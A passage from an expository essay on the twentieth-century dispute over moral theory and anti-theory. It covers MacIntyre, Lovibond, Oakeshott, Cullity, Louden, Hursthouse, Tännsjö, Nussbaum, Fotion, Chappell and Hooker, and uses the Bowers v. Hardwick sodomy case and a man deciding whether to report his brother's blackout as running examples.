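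But both sides in Hardwick's case appealed to American tradition, and nothing in that tradition determined which part of it should give way. In 2003 the Court overruled its decision, citing a liberty it had already recognized in cases about marriage and contraception. A critic in a country with no respect for private life would have found less support in her own tradition. She could still appeal to the few principles that Hampshire traced to human nature, and to that extent he rejects line 2 as well.

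### Learning that a tradition has failed

MacIntyre used the word "tradition" differently from conservatives. In a passage quoted in *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition*, he complains that they follow Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, in contrasting tradition with reason and with conflict. MacIntyre thought that all reasoning, including that of modern physicists, takes place within some tradition, and that people can, through criticism and invention, go beyond what earlier members of their tradition thought.

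MacIntyre's essay in the anthology begins with a man who believes that his employers value him highly until they suddenly fire him. Everything he took as evidence of their regard now looks ambiguous, which MacIntyre called an epistemological crisis. To recover, the man needs a new story that explains both why his old belief was reasonable and how it misled him. Traditions go through similar crises. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, lists MacIntyre's three later requirements for a solution: it must solve the problem that caused the crisis, explain why the old view was open to that kind of failure, and fit both into the longer history of the tradition. According to *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001), people may also find the solution in another tradition, and converting to it need not then be irrational.

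MacIntyre therefore rejects line 2, because people can learn from outsiders, and line 3, because a tradition can fail by its own standards. He does not think this leads to certainty. The blog post *Epistemological Crises and Dramatic Narrative* (2006) quotes his view that the most we can claim for a belief is that it is "the best account anyone has been able to give so far".

American psychiatry went through something like such a crisis over homosexuality, which it had long classified as a mental disorder. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study in which experts could not tell thirty homosexual men from thirty heterosexual men by their results on standard personality tests. She also had a good explanation for the earlier mistake, since psychiatrists had mostly studied homosexual men who were patients or prisoners. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality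 from its list of disorders in 1973. An opponent of the ban could use this history against anyone who defended it on medical grounds.

It would not move someone who thought that God forbids homosexual acts, since he had never relied on the psychiatrists. His church might have no crisis, and MacIntyre does not explain how to start one. MacIntyre's own career also gives reason to doubt that the method favours reform. First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* calls him neither a Burkean conservative nor a liberal and describes his conversion from Marxism to Thomism, the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, who thought homosexual acts were sins against nature.

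### Criticism by imagination

Lovibond drew on Wittgenstein to argue that moral judgments can be true in the same way as other judgments, because we decide whether either kind is true by the standards of a shared language. This seems to make things worse for the dissenter, whose judgment violates those standards. Lovibond answered that a practice continues only because people take part in it, so each of them is partly responsible for it and can stop taking part. The standards are also somewhat loose. A dissenter can imagine a way of life in which her judgment would be ordinary, start to speak and act accordingly, and hope that others will join her. Line 2 is false on this view, since people can judge by standards that no community has yet adopted.

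Suppose that in 1955 a woman says that her brother and the man he has lived with for twenty years are married. Her neighbours think she is joking or confused. She means that the two men look after each other, share their money and will grieve as widowers do. She is asking her neighbours to see that the word "married" fits, sixty years before the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage.

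She seems to have been right already in 1955, at least about what the two men deserved. Lovibond has difficulty saying so, because if truth in ethics depends on accepted standards, the woman's judgment seems to have become true only when her side won. A fascist can also imagine a new way of life and persuade people to join it. Lovibond could reply that the fascist, unlike the woman, has to distort the existing meaning of words like "cruel". This is a good reply, but it relies more on the standards people already share than on imagination.

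Lovibond also accused Iris Murdoch of treating the imagination as an enemy of moral and political progress. *Imagination and Politics in Iris Murdoch's Moral Philosophy* answers that Murdoch distrusted only fantasy and considered moral imagination, which helps us appreciate other people as individuals, part of virtue. Hardwick might have won if Justice Lewis Powell had had more moral imagination. While the Court was considering the case, Powell told one of his clerks, who was gay, that he had never met a homosexual. Powell cast the deciding vote for the ban and said four years later that he had probably made a mistake.

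### Accepting the conclusion

Oakeshott and Scruton largely accept that people cannot judge their moral practice as a whole, but they do not regard this as a defect.

Oakeshott distinguished two forms of moral life. In one, people act from habits of feeling and conduct that they learn as they learn their native language. In the other, they choose ideals, such as liberty or justice, and try to apply them. He thought that any actual morality mixes the two, and that the pursuit of ideals had become dominant in the modern West, with bad results. Laursen (2013), in *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the paradoxes*, quotes his warning that "every moral ideal is potentially an obsession". People who care only about justice, for instance, forget charity. *オークショット「バベルの塔」*, a Japanese commentary on the essay, compares the balance he wanted to the Confucian doctrine of the mean, and adds that no formula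 can fix the right proportion of liberty to order.

*Traditions encourage openness* (2019) reports that Oakeshott held that custom always adapts to circumstances and is only "blind as a bat", meaning that it finds its way without seeing where it is going. He objected to pursuing perfection directly. In his view, an individual may take that risk and may be forgiven if he fails, but a society that takes it gets a chaos of conflicting ideals.

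He would probably have told an opponent of the ban that custom was already changing. Georgia had hardly prosecuted anyone for private homosexual acts in decades, and the district attorney dropped the charge against Hardwick. But a man can lose his job or his children because of a law that nobody enforces, and people may die before custom changes. Ending the ban was also a modest aim. A woman could support it because she wanted the police to leave her brother alone, without pursuing perfection.

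Oakeshott's advice also assumes that a society has customs worth following. *The Roots of Conservatism*, a critical essay in the magazine *Dissent*, gives the example of a British colony whose rulers drew its borders without regard for tribal boundaries. The people of such a colony may have several conflicting traditions and none in common, so they have to discuss what they want.

The opponent can use Scruton's own argument against the ban, although his position seems to help her even less because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to change a custom. If customs give people's choices their meaning, then the ban did serious harm to homosexuals by shutting them out of courtship, marriage and public mourning. The journalist Andrew Sullivan, who considered himself a conservative, made a case of this kind in *The New Republic* in August 1989, three months after the anthology came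 out. He argued for gay marriage as a way of extending the old custom to more people.

Simpson, too, thought that moral conservatism could be more open to reform. His 1987 article proposes an extended version, which recognizes some universal human purposes and leaves a society's direction to public deliberation. This would help the opponent a good deal, since she could argue in that deliberation that everyone needs love and companionship. But universal purposes are a standard that does not come from any one community's practice, so Simpson avoids the charge partly by giving up line 2.

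### A demanding conclusion from kindness

Some of the best evidence against the charge came five years after the anthology, in Cullity's argument that affluent people ought to contribute to international aid. He thought giving nothing is wrong in the same way as letting a child drown in front of you. Peter Singer had defended this conclusion in 1972 with the general principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. An anti-theorist can reject the principle, point out that in practice people do distinguish a child drowning in front of them from one starving far away, and deny that any theory could show them wrong.

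Cullity therefore started from what kind people already do. A kind person pulls the child out of the water because the child's life is in danger and she can save it, and she needs no further reason. When a kind person does not help, something explains how her refusal is compatible with kindness. If the rescue would probably kill her, she can care about the child and still put her own life first. If she refuses to massage a torturer's tired arms, she does so out of concern for his victims.

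A starving child on another continent needs help as badly as a child drowning in a pond, and being far away does not make her less worthy of concern. Cullity concluded that ignoring her is unkind, and also unjust, because it gives far too much weight to one's own comfort. He made a parallel argument about slaveholders, who knew that it would be callous to enslave people of their own race and relied on false beliefs about other races. Without those beliefs, a difference in skin colour does not make the same treatment any less callous.

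The conclusion is very demanding. Suppose someone has given enough to save a hundred people, at a total cost so large that she could have refused to pay it to save one life. She can still save one more person for a small sum, and refusing him still seems unkind. Cullity thought this problem had a solution but did not offer one in the article. He also called his case presumptive, because it assumes that aid saves lives and that nobody can find a better excuse for not giving than distance.

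Some critics will suspect that Cullity brought in a theory by insisting that exceptions need an explanation. He answered that anyone who treats something as a reason in one case must do so in the next, unless she can point to a relevant difference. This is close to Hare's universalizability, which Winch and Noddings both attacked. But Cullity did not derive kindness from anything more basic, and it is hard to see how people could give each other reasons without some such requirement. His argument counts heavily against line 5, because it uses two virtues that nearly everybody accepts to condemn the way most comfortable people live.

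Cullity did not discuss the ban on homosexual acts, but his method suits it well. Sending a man to prison for sleeping with another man seems unkind, so defenders of the ban have to explain how they can do it and still care about him. Neither disgust nor the age of the custom explains that. A defender who believes the law may save the man from hell has the right kind of explanation, as the Inquisition did, and the argument must then be about whether that belief is true.

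### Theorists and the customs of their day

Moral theorists may be just as attached to custom. Aristotle, whom some critics would count as a theorist, defended slavery by arguing that some people are slaves by nature. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" as long as it aimed at their improvement. He had just spent thirty-five years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant condemned homosexual acts as a wrong to humanity in one's own person, and allowed no exceptions.

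Bentham is the best example on the other side. In about 1785, when men in England could hang for sodomy, he wrote a long essay on the subject. He found that such acts did very little harm to anybody and concluded that the law should not punish them. The greatest happiness principle gave him a standard that he could hardly have got from the customs around him. He never dared to publish the essay, which first appeared in 1978.

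Many Kantians now say that Kant misapplied his own principle. But an anti-theorist can make a similar argument about the people who defended the ban, since most of them thought of themselves as kind.

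## The defence of moral theory, 1984 to 2000

Other philosophers began to answer the case against theory while it was still taking shape. Robert Louden, who taught at the University of Southern Maine, started with the alternative many of the critics preferred, an ethics of character. In "On Some Vices of Virtue Ethics" (1984), he argued that it leaves out several things people reasonably expect from moral philosophy.

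### What an ethics of character leaves out

In *Kant's Virtue Ethics*, Louden (1986) contrasts virtue ethicists, who begin with the good person, with utilitarians, who begin with good states of affairs. He thinks each group tries to derive too much from a single idea, and he wants to combine virtues and rules.

Suppose Joe's brother, a lorry driver, blacked out at home last week. He has told only Joe and begs him to keep quiet because he would lose his licence. A virtue ethicist may advise Joe to do what a good person would do, but Joe is asking because he doesn't know what that is. Philosophers who focus on character can also overlook what somebody has done. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, and a philosopher who considered only his intentions would miss most of the tragedy.

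Louden also thought that a community must mark some acts as intolerable, because people can't go on living together if some of them commit such acts freely. MacIntyre had said much the same in *After Virtue* (1981). A list of good qualities doesn't mark any act as intolerable. It suggests that a murderer merely falls much further short of an ideal than a stingy person does.

Finally, if the right act is whatever a virtuous person would do, people need to know who is virtuous. They can't go by conduct alone, because the same act can have different motives. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper may charge fair prices because it is right or because it is good for business. And if people call someone virtuous because she does the right thing, they must already know what the right thing is. People also change, so a correct judgment of someone's character may go out of date.

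Rosalind Hursthouse gave the best-known answer in "Virtue Theory and Abortion" (1991) and *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She pointed out that every virtue yields an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and every vice a prohibition, such as "do not do what is callous". People can use these rules without a saint to imitate. The list is long because English has many words for faults, and some of them cover things that a rule about rights would miss. Hursthouse argued that a woman who has every right to an abortion may still have one for a callous or light-minded reason, while another woman may have one without any fault.

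Joe's rules seem to conflict, since it would be honest to report his brother and loyal to keep silent. Hursthouse thought that many such conflicts disappear when people understand the virtues better. Helping a man to go on driving until he kills somebody is not kind, and a loyal brother might give him until Friday to report the blackout himself. Where a conflict remains, virtue ethicists face no greater difficulty than Ross, whose independent duties also conflict.

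The rules also help with intolerable acts. Aristotle held that the names of adultery, theft and murder imply that they are bad, so nobody can commit them in the right way or at the right time. Loveless, in a University of Chicago dissertation, gives a similar account of right action, on which any unjust or intemperate act is wrong and any act that conflicts with no virtue is right. This account works only if "unjust" describes the act as well as the motive. Some virtue ethicists have made rightness depend entirely on the agent's inner life, and *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* objects that people can plainly do wrong from good motives. Joe would do so if he kept quiet purely out of love.

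Virtuous people are hard to recognize, but rival theories have a similar difficulty. Tännsjö (1998) admits in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* that utilitarians can never know whether any particular act is right.

With Hursthouse's rules, virtue ethicists can answer the charge that they have nothing to say about acts, though the rules are little help to someone with a crude idea of honesty. The rules are also general standards, which makes virtue ethics look more like a theory. Swanton (2001) notes in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action* that some virtue ethicists had by then explicitly offered a criterion of right action. An anti-theorist who recommends virtue *instead of* theory has to explain why these accounts don't count as theories.

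### A picture that fits neither Aristotle nor Kant

Louden took virtue seriously but did not accept that doing so means giving up moral theory. In *Perspectives in Moral Philosophy*, an interview by Dall'Agnol and Ferreira (2002), he recalled that philosophers in his student days usually recognized only two traditions, the Kantian and the utilitarian, and that he argued for virtue ethics as a third in some of his first publications. He discussed anti-theory in *Virtue Ethics and Anti-Theory* (1990) and then at length in *Morality and moral theory* (1992), which includes a chapter on what anti-theorists mean by "theory" and another on whether Aristotle and Kant produced one.

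Louden answered that the critics had attacked a caricature. Aristotle warned that people must judge what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do, so he did not promise that they could deduce verdicts from a theory. Kant did not claim to have invented a principle that other people lacked. When a reviewer complained that the *Groundwork* contained only a new formula, Kant asked who would want to be the first discoverer of morality, as if the world had not known what duty was before him. Louden read both philosophers as studying how ordinary people deliberate and trying to draw out the principles already implicit in their thinking.

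Louden denied that Kant meant the categorical imperative, his test of whether a maxim could be a law for everyone, as a step-by-step procedure for every situation, but the evidence is mixed. In the *Groundwork*, Kant compares it to a compass with which ordinary people can tell good from bad "in every case that occurs". Louden could reply that a compass shows a direction without choosing the road. Still, critics had some reason to think Kant was promising more than a broad reminder.

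Louden's own idea of a moral theory is close to the one he finds in Aristotle and Kant. He traces the word "theory" to a Greek verb for observing from a distance, and he thinks a theorist should stand back and try to see how the parts of moral life fit together. The resulting principles help people work out their basic duties but don't settle what someone must do in a particular situation. Joe may be sure that he mustn't help to put strangers in danger, but he will still have to find out how likely another blackout is and whether his brother would listen to a doctor.

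Louden agreed with Pincoffs that agents and their lives come before right acts. In his 1992 book, he described morality as primarily a matter of what people do to themselves rather than to others. He hoped this would close the gap that critics such as Williams saw between morality's demands and a person's own point of view. If Joe asks what sort of man he is becoming, nobody has imposed the question on him. But this seems an odd place for Joe to start, since the main reason to report the blackout is that somebody else might die.

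Louden also held that moral theories serve several real and indispensable human needs. The interview suggests one of them. As a teenager in California during the Vietnam War, he argued about the war with his father, a conservative computer scientist, and read history in the town library in the evenings to prepare. Two ministers who lived nearby sometimes joined in. Everyone was sure of being right, but no fact or proof settled the matter, and Louden began to wonder what made any of their positions right. Someone who wonders this wants to see how a verdict on the war connects with whatever else she believes about killing and governments. She may also need something to keep in mind when she is unsure what to do, which is how Louden understood Kant's principle.

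Louden recognized that wanting a theory does not guarantee that there is a good one, and said that the larger issue was whether the demand for theory could be made legitimate. Baier could accept most of what he offered to meet that demand, because Hume's mental geography was also an attempt to stand back and see how people's moral feelings and habits fit together. Louden agreed that many existing theories are too abstract and obscure, and he wanted better ones. Their disagreement is therefore partly about the word "theory" and partly about whom the critics had in mind, since some hospital ethicists and textbook writers did believe in deducing verdicts, even if Kant didn't.

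When interviewers asked Louden about Williams's view that reflection destroys morality, he called the idea that it always does so "romantic hyperbole". Williams's claim was narrower: he had argued that reflection can destroy ethical *knowledge*. For example, people in a traditional village may know which acts are "unchaste" in their sense of the word. If they begin to ask whether chastity matters, they may stop using the concept and lose that knowledge, and they may be better off without it. Someone who accepts this can still agree with Louden that people should reflect more.

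### Principles as hypotheses

Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian, defended a much more systematic theory, in which one principle covers every case. His main opponents were particularists such as Jonathan Dancy, who hold that a feature which counts in favour of one act may count against another. Tännsjö's *In Defence of Theory in Ethics* (1995) begins by noting that a utilitarian can agree. The fact that a shot would kill a man normally makes firing wrong, but it may make firing right if he is about to blow up a train. Both verdicts follow from the greatest happiness principle. A particularist therefore has to show that no principle explains why the same feature counts differently in different cases.

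In *Truth in Ethics, Truth in Science*, Tännsjö proposed testing whether a moral principle is true in the way scientists test a hypothesis. The data are people's considered moral intuitions, meaning the immediate reactions to cases that they still have after examining where those reactions come from. A principle must fit these intuitions and explain them better than its rivals do, and a simple and general principle has an advantage. Clarke had also defended a method based on coherence, but he allowed a coherent outlook to contain vague principles and unresolved conflicts.

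Tännsjö illustrates the test with two rival hypotheses, utilitarianism and the sanctity-of-life doctrine. As he defines it, the doctrine also requires people to maximize well-being, but never by intentionally killing an innocent person. In the trolley problem, both hypotheses permit turning the trolley from the five people to the one, because whoever turns it foresees the one death but does not intend it. Few people would push a big man off a bridge to stop the trolley, which supports the sanctity-of-life doctrine. But many would turn the trolley onto a loop of track where only a big man's body stops it from reaching the five, which supports utilitarianism. Tännsjö thinks that no plausible theory fits all these reactions, so people must give some of them up. He wants them to learn how their reactions arise and see which ones they still have afterwards, a process he calls "cognitive psychotherapy".

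Pincoffs would have disliked this choice of data. Tännsjö uses thought experiments because nobody can know whether a real act maximized well-being, whereas a philosopher can stipulate this in a thought experiment. But Rawls excluded hypothetical cases from his evidence in 1951. One reason to do so is that people have often judged broken promises but have never had to judge whether to push a stranger off a bridge, so their reactions to the second may be much less reliable.

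Casuists prefer to rely on judgments about real cases. According to Aoudjit, Toulmin claimed that the members of his national commission always agreed about particular cases as long as they put their general principles aside. Tännsjö replied with the example of the Warnock Committee, which advised the British government on embryo research in 1984. Its members disagreed about whether to allow any such research. This is a fair answer to Toulmin, but it also raises a problem for Tännsjö, because people who disagree about cases have no shared data for testing a principle.

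Tännsjö accepts that ethics may differ from science here. Two physicists who disagree about whether a positron has passed through a cloud chamber can at least agree that there is a trace of a certain shape. He thinks people who disagree about ethics have nothing similarly neutral to agree on. So he may be justified in believing in utilitarianism while the Pope is justified in believing in the sanctity of life, although they can't both be right.

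It is also unclear what would refute Tännsjö's hypothesis. In his 1998 book, he accepts that we may have to torture one person to make many very happy people happier by an amount too small for them to notice. Most people would treat this as a failed prediction, but Tännsjö keeps the principle because he finds it more plausible overall than its rivals. Scientists sometimes do the same. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and looked for an unknown planet, Neptune, which they found in 1846. But anyone who doubted them could look through a telescope, and Tännsjö has no comparable evidence to show someone who is horrified by the torture.

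### Do moral principles explain anything?

Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, had raised a deeper doubt in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, the best explanation of her observation includes a particle that passed through the chamber. When someone sees children set fire to a cat and thinks it wrong, his upbringing and feelings are enough to explain why he thinks so, without assuming that it is wrong. Moral principles therefore don't seem to explain moral observations the way physical laws explain physical ones.

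Tännsjö offered utilitarianism as an explanation of why certain judgments are true, not of why people make them. *Inference to the Best Explanation and Justification in Ethics* (1997) likewise defends moral explanation as a valid but limited method, analogous to scientific explanation rather than an instance of it.

*The Method of Moral Hypothesis* (Makin 2012), a dissertation from Baier's old university, sets out to support Baier's suspicion of theory. Makin thinks the comparison with science confuses evidence with reasons. Paw-prints and an overturned dustbin are evidence that a raccoon is in the house, but they are not the reason it is there. If telling Jones a certain story would hurt her feelings, however, that *is* the reason it would be wrong to tell her. Makin argues that theorists who treat intuitions as evidence leave themselves open to moral scepticism, because the best explanation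 of the intuitions will always be something like upbringing or evolution, which involves no moral facts.

Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, doubts that principles explain even why an act is right. Suppose that Joe ought to report his brother, and that this would maximize happiness. The utilitarian principle has two possible readings:

- An act is required if and only if, *and because*, it maximizes happiness. If this gives the whole reason, the fact that reporting would maximize happiness is enough to explain why Joe must do it, and the principle adds nothing to the explanation.
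- Necessarily, an act is required if and only if it maximizes happiness. On this reading the two things always go together, but that is not enough for an explanation. Necessarily, a whole number is even if and only if the next one is odd, yet we would not explain why 4 is even by saying that 5 is odd.

Berker concludes that moral principles summarize many particular explanations and do not themselves explain anything. Tännsjö can still say that facts about happiness explain why each right act is right, and that utilitarianism is the claim that nothing else ever does. That claim could be true, and cases could count for or against it. The analogy with science may also survive, since some philosophers think that scientific laws are summaries too. But if principles only summarize what is already true of particular cases, it is harder to see why a principle should overrule a firm judgment about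 one of them. Noble had made a similar point when she denied that principles justify the judgments they organize.

Makin thinks that people are generally right to reject a principle that conflicts with a strong moral conviction. This is reassuring when the conviction is that torture is wrong, but the segregationists at Pincoffs's school-board meeting also had strong convictions, and Nussbaum thought that convictions like theirs showed why people need theories.

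### Bad theories in ordinary life

Nussbaum appeared among the critics of theory in the 1989 anthology, but she defends theory in *Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory* (2000). The two positions are compatible because she distinguishes a theory from a system of rules. A school can ban hats without giving a reason. A moral theory has to include reasons that are connected with one another, and a way for people to test their rules. It can also leave room for the fine perception she praised in the anthology, as Aristotle's does.

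In her later article on literature, Nussbaum argues that ordinary thinking is already a "tissue of half-baked theories", which people pick up from popular economics, religion, astrology and sexist convention. She is answering anti-theorists, who often write as if daily life had no theories until philosophers introduced them. Few people achieve fine perception, and the rest won't achieve it just because philosophers stop theorizing. Cueni and Queloz quote her joke that Williams seems to expect the absence of theory to leave us with "people like Bernard Williams", who criticize themselves energetically and have no other theory to mislead them.

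Nussbaum thinks people need good theories partly to recognize distorted practices and bad theories. A woman whose parents taught her that wives should obey may feel guilty about taking a job, and the guilt will seem natural to her. One of the opening quotations in Nussbaum's chapter is Mill's complaint that people call "instinct" whatever they find in themselves and cannot trace to any rational foundation. An account of equal dignity gives the woman a reason to ask where her guilt comes from. It can also extend people's concern, since someone who believes in human dignity but has never considered what foreigners deserve will have to do so.

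Theory also corrects self-interest. If Joe's brother pays half of their mother's rent, Joe may find it easy to believe that loyalty matters more than the danger to other drivers. Nussbaum follows Kant, who wrote that innocence is glorious but "easily led astray". She thinks that a person who has already worked out what his principles imply can rely on them when he is tempted. Even philosophers' strange vocabulary can help, because Joe has to look at his reasons as an outsider would when he asks whether everyone could adopt his policy on dangerous drivers.

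Finally, theory can give moral ideas a form in which they can shape laws and institutions. Sexual harassment is a good example. In the 1970s, some American judges dismissed women's complaints about their bosses' advances as private matters. In 1979 the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that such advances were a form of sex discrimination, because they made a woman's job depend on something that employers seldom asked of men. The Supreme Court accepted in 1986 that sexual harassment can violate anti-discrimination law. Nussbaum remarks that a clear theory stops people from pretending that asking for sexual favours at work is compatible with equal treatment.

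Baier could accept the example but draw a different conclusion. MacKinnon relied on what women said about their working lives and on a view about how men use power, and Baier had never objected to theories about society. MacKinnon also did not need to deduce her conclusion from a single principle. Nussbaum counts both astrology and Kant's ethics as theories, so her argument shows only that people need something better than their unexamined assumptions, and a history book might provide it. Cueni and Queloz similarly reply that the practical pressures Nussbaum describes are real but call for less than a full ethical theory.

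The claim about self-interest is partly psychological, and the evidence for it is not encouraging. In a survey of American professors that the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust reported in 2014, ethicists were much more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating meat was wrong, but not detectably less likely to have eaten some at their last evening meal. A clever person can also use a theory to excuse himself. Joe might argue that his mother's eviction is certain and an accident only possible, and call this a utilitarian calculation. Nussbaum admits that a theory will do little for people who are thoroughly corrupt. Her argument needs it to help fairly decent people, and knowing that they are doing wrong may at least be a start for them.

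### Which attack the defences answer

Many of these arguments show that the critics defined moral theory too narrowly. Louden makes this point in defence of Aristotle and Kant, and Nussbaum makes the same complaint about Cora Diamond, a Wittgensteinian philosopher who accused moral philosophers of assuming that the facts of a case are obvious and only the choice is difficult. Nussbaum agrees that this is a serious mistake, but she thinks Diamond found it mostly in lesser figures such as William Frankena, who wrote a popular textbook, and that Kant almost certainly did not make it. The critics can accept this and still keep all their objections to the textbook. The defenders' position also has a drawback, because a theory that leaves most decisions to judgment is less useful to a committee that cannot agree.

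Tännsjö answers the attack on systematic principles by arguing that if utilitarianism best explains the judgments that survive scrutiny, people have good reason to accept the kind of system Baier thought they could do without. The strength of his argument depends on how willing his readers are to give up judgments that don't fit utilitarianism.

Louden's objections of 1984 show that people need some rules about acts, but these rules need not form a system. Most of Nussbaum's arguments also support explicit standards more than a system, though her point about self-interest may go further. If Joe accepts a dozen principles without ranking them, he can appeal to loyalty when the rent is due and to public safety when the driver is somebody else's brother. Ranking them in advance would make this harder. Baier could answer that one specific rule would work just as well, such as Britain's requirement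 that drivers report blackouts to the licensing authority. But that rule applies to Joe's brother, and Joe still has to decide what to do if his brother ignores it.

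## How the dispute over theory narrowed after 2000

Louden and Nussbaum had defended theories that leave many decisions to judgment. After 2000, some philosophers who sympathized with the critics concluded that they had no objection to such theories. In *Finding a Place for Moral Theory*, the philosopher Nora Hämäläinen argues that the critics were right about decision procedures but risked losing valuable insights if they rejected theory altogether. She sees no need to abandon moral theory if people treat it as partial, preliminary and plural.

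"Is Moral Theory Harmful in Practice?" (2009) asked whether the critics' old charge still held. Anscombe, Baier, Winch, Phillips and Williams had all suggested that at least some theories damage people's moral thinking. By 2009 many philosophers considered the strongest versions of this charge out of date, because moral philosophy had become much broader, partly thanks to the critics themselves. The complaint that moral philosophers ignored character and novels had some merit in 1985, but philosophers had since written many books on both.

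Theorists had also lost support. According to *Review of 'Intuition, Theory and Anti-Theory in Ethics'* (2016), earlier generations of philosophers had mostly accepted that a morally serious person needs principles, but ethicists were now largely divided on the question.

### Strong and weak theories

Nick Fotion argued in *Theory vs. Anti-theory in Ethics* (2014) that the whole conflict rested on too narrow an idea of theory, because both sides had in mind what he called strong theory. A strong theory organizes and justifies people's moral views, produces universalizable norms and explains the procedure for reaching them. It is also complete (able to deal with every moral problem), privileged (meant to defeat its rivals) and irreplaceable (presented as the true account of morality).

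Fotion found that most actual theories fail at least some of these tests. Just war theory applies only to war and the threat of war, and Rawls's theory only to justice, mainly in liberal societies. Fotion proposed dropping completeness, privilege and irreplaceability and keeping the other requirements largely unchanged. The resulting "weak" theories can be used together. An officer might use just war theory to decide whether he may shell a town, and a theory of virtue to think about how he treats his own men.

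Hämäläinen objects that Fotion never shows who held the strong view. Several of the theorists he names at the start do not, by his own account, have strong theories. Weak theories also produce universalizable norms, which many critics objected to. Her main complaint is that he misses what Baier, Taylor, MacIntyre and Williams were trying to do. They thought that everyone's moral ideas, including a theorist's, rest on a cultural framework that philosophers often know too little about. They wanted to understand these frameworks, which is why Baier directed philosophers to historians and anthropologists.

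Taylor criticized theories of what is right that leave out what is good. Fotion took him to mean that such theories are incomplete, in which case what they say about the right could still be true. Hämäläinen answers that, in Taylor's view, these theories do rely on an idea of the good, but their proponents have not noticed it. Suppose a theorist holds that the state should favour no particular way of life, and that every child should therefore stay at school long enough to be able to choose one. An Amish father who wants his daughter to leave at fourteen and work on the farm will not find this neutral, because it assumes that a life is better if the person living it has chosen it.

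This seems a good objection to Fotion, since adding another partial theory would not help the theorist notice his own assumptions. But a legislator who perfectly understands both the theorist and the Amish father still has to set a school-leaving age.

### Chappell against a master factor

Sophie Grace Chappell has continued the older quarrel. She thinks theorists go wrong by looking for a single factor, such as utility or universalizability, that explains why any act is right or wrong. Her example in a 2009 book, which Nelson reviews in *Ethics and Experience*, is murder. On the usual theories, murder is wrong because it treats the victim unfairly or deprives him of future goods. Chappell replies that the murderer destroys a person more than he deprives a person of something, and that most theories leave this out.

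If someone painlessly killed a lonely man whom nobody would miss and brought a happier man into existence in his place, the world would contain no less happiness, but the first man would still be dead. A utilitarian has to say that his death matters only through its effects on happiness. A theorist could count the destruction of a person as a wrong in itself, but his theory would then include more than one factor.

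Chappell also thinks theories are detailed in the wrong places. She borrows Williams's example of a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife *and* because morality permits husbands to save their wives, Williams thought he had "one thought too many". According to the review *Knowing What to Do*, she also finds theories weak as motivation, because we can imagine someone dying for her ideals but hardly for overall utility. This may underestimate utilitarians. In 2003 the American property investor Zell Kravinsky gave a kidney to a stranger. He put his own risk of dying at one in 4,000, and reasoned that keeping the kidney would mean valuing his life at 4,000 times the stranger's.

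The same review describes how theorists can accommodate some of these criticisms. A criterion of rightness need not be a decision procedure, so a utilitarian can advise the husband not to calculate. The reviewer thinks Chappell sometimes dismisses such replies too quickly.

Chappell recommends an ethical outlook in place of a theory. An outlook is a set of deeply held views about what is worth living and dying for, what is admirable, and what we must never do. It need not be very systematic, but it should be as coherent and defensible as possible. Nelson would like to hear more about how reason disciplines such an outlook. Chappell gives part of the answer in a later essay, which Mancini (2017) discusses in *Intuition, Theory and Anti-theory in Ethics*. When two beliefs conflict, Chappell holds a "credibility contest" between them and keeps the more credible one. Some beliefs, such as that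 murder and child abuse are bad, are more credible than any belief that conflicts with them, so a clever argument against them must contain a mistake.

Mancini objects that Chappell explains how people acquire these certainties, mostly from their parents, but not what makes them basic. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, writing in the same collection, doubt that it is easy to tell which moral judgments are obvious. Many slaveholders' children learned from their parents that slavery was obviously all right. Chappell can answer that the rest of what a person believes supports a real certainty, whereas belief in slavery needed much protection from the evidence. This answer is plausible, but it makes the certainty depend on how well a person's beliefs fit together, as Clarke's coherentist theory did.

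### Hooker's modest defence

Brad Hooker defended theory against Williams in a 2012 chapter. According to the review *Luck, Value, and Commitment*, his main argument is that ordinary moral thought already requires a little theorizing. People make moral judgments at different levels of generality. A man may believe that one should never lie, that he was right to tell his aunt he liked her scarf when he didn't, and that his colleague was wrong to praise a dull report. Hooker argues that people should check such judgments for inconsistencies, and that doing so is a kind of theorizing.

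Hooker recommends reflective equilibrium and leaves open whether there is a single basic principle, a method for settling conflicts between principles, a common scale of values, or a way to codify morality. The reviewer doubts that people must search all their beliefs for inconsistencies, however trivial, before a problem arises. Even if they must, that duty doesn't settle which of his three judgments the man should give up. The reviewer adds that Williams also accepted reflective equilibrium but contrasted it with moral theory. On this point, Hooker and Williams disagree mainly about whether to call it "theory."

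They do disagree about where to start. Hooker begins from intuitions that he thinks are credible without argument, such as "Everyone matters morally". The reviewer replies that people once had to argue for this idea, and quotes Williams's remark that our ethical ideas are "a very complex historical deposit". Hooker could say that people sometimes need an argument to lose a prejudice before they can see what is obvious. But he would then need a way to distinguish losing a prejudice from acquiring one, and history would probably help with that.

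### Who must justify what to whom

Cueni and Queloz ask why anyone wants a moral theory. They explain the demand that people state their values as explicit principles, make them consistent and justify them in words. Their explanation starts from a simple situation and adds facts about modern life.

People who value different things come into conflict and need some way to settle it. Drawing lots might do, but someone has to enforce the results, and mere coercion breeds resentment. Villagers may accept a decision because they know and trust the person who made it, but people in a country of millions cannot know their officials, and few now believe that God appointed those officials. So they want to be able to check that a decision was reasonable and impartial, which they can do if officials state their principles, apply them consistently and give reasons.

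How much system this requires depends on three things: who has to decide, which cases they must be able to decide, and to whom their reasons must make sense. The strongest demand is that everyone should be able to decide any conceivable case, consistently with all the others, in terms that make sense to anyone. Meeting it would require something like utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. People could not rely on what they happen to agree about, because they would have to settle conflicts that nobody has actually had. They would also have to avoid thick concepts like "cruel", which may belong to one community, and use only thin ones like "right" and "good".

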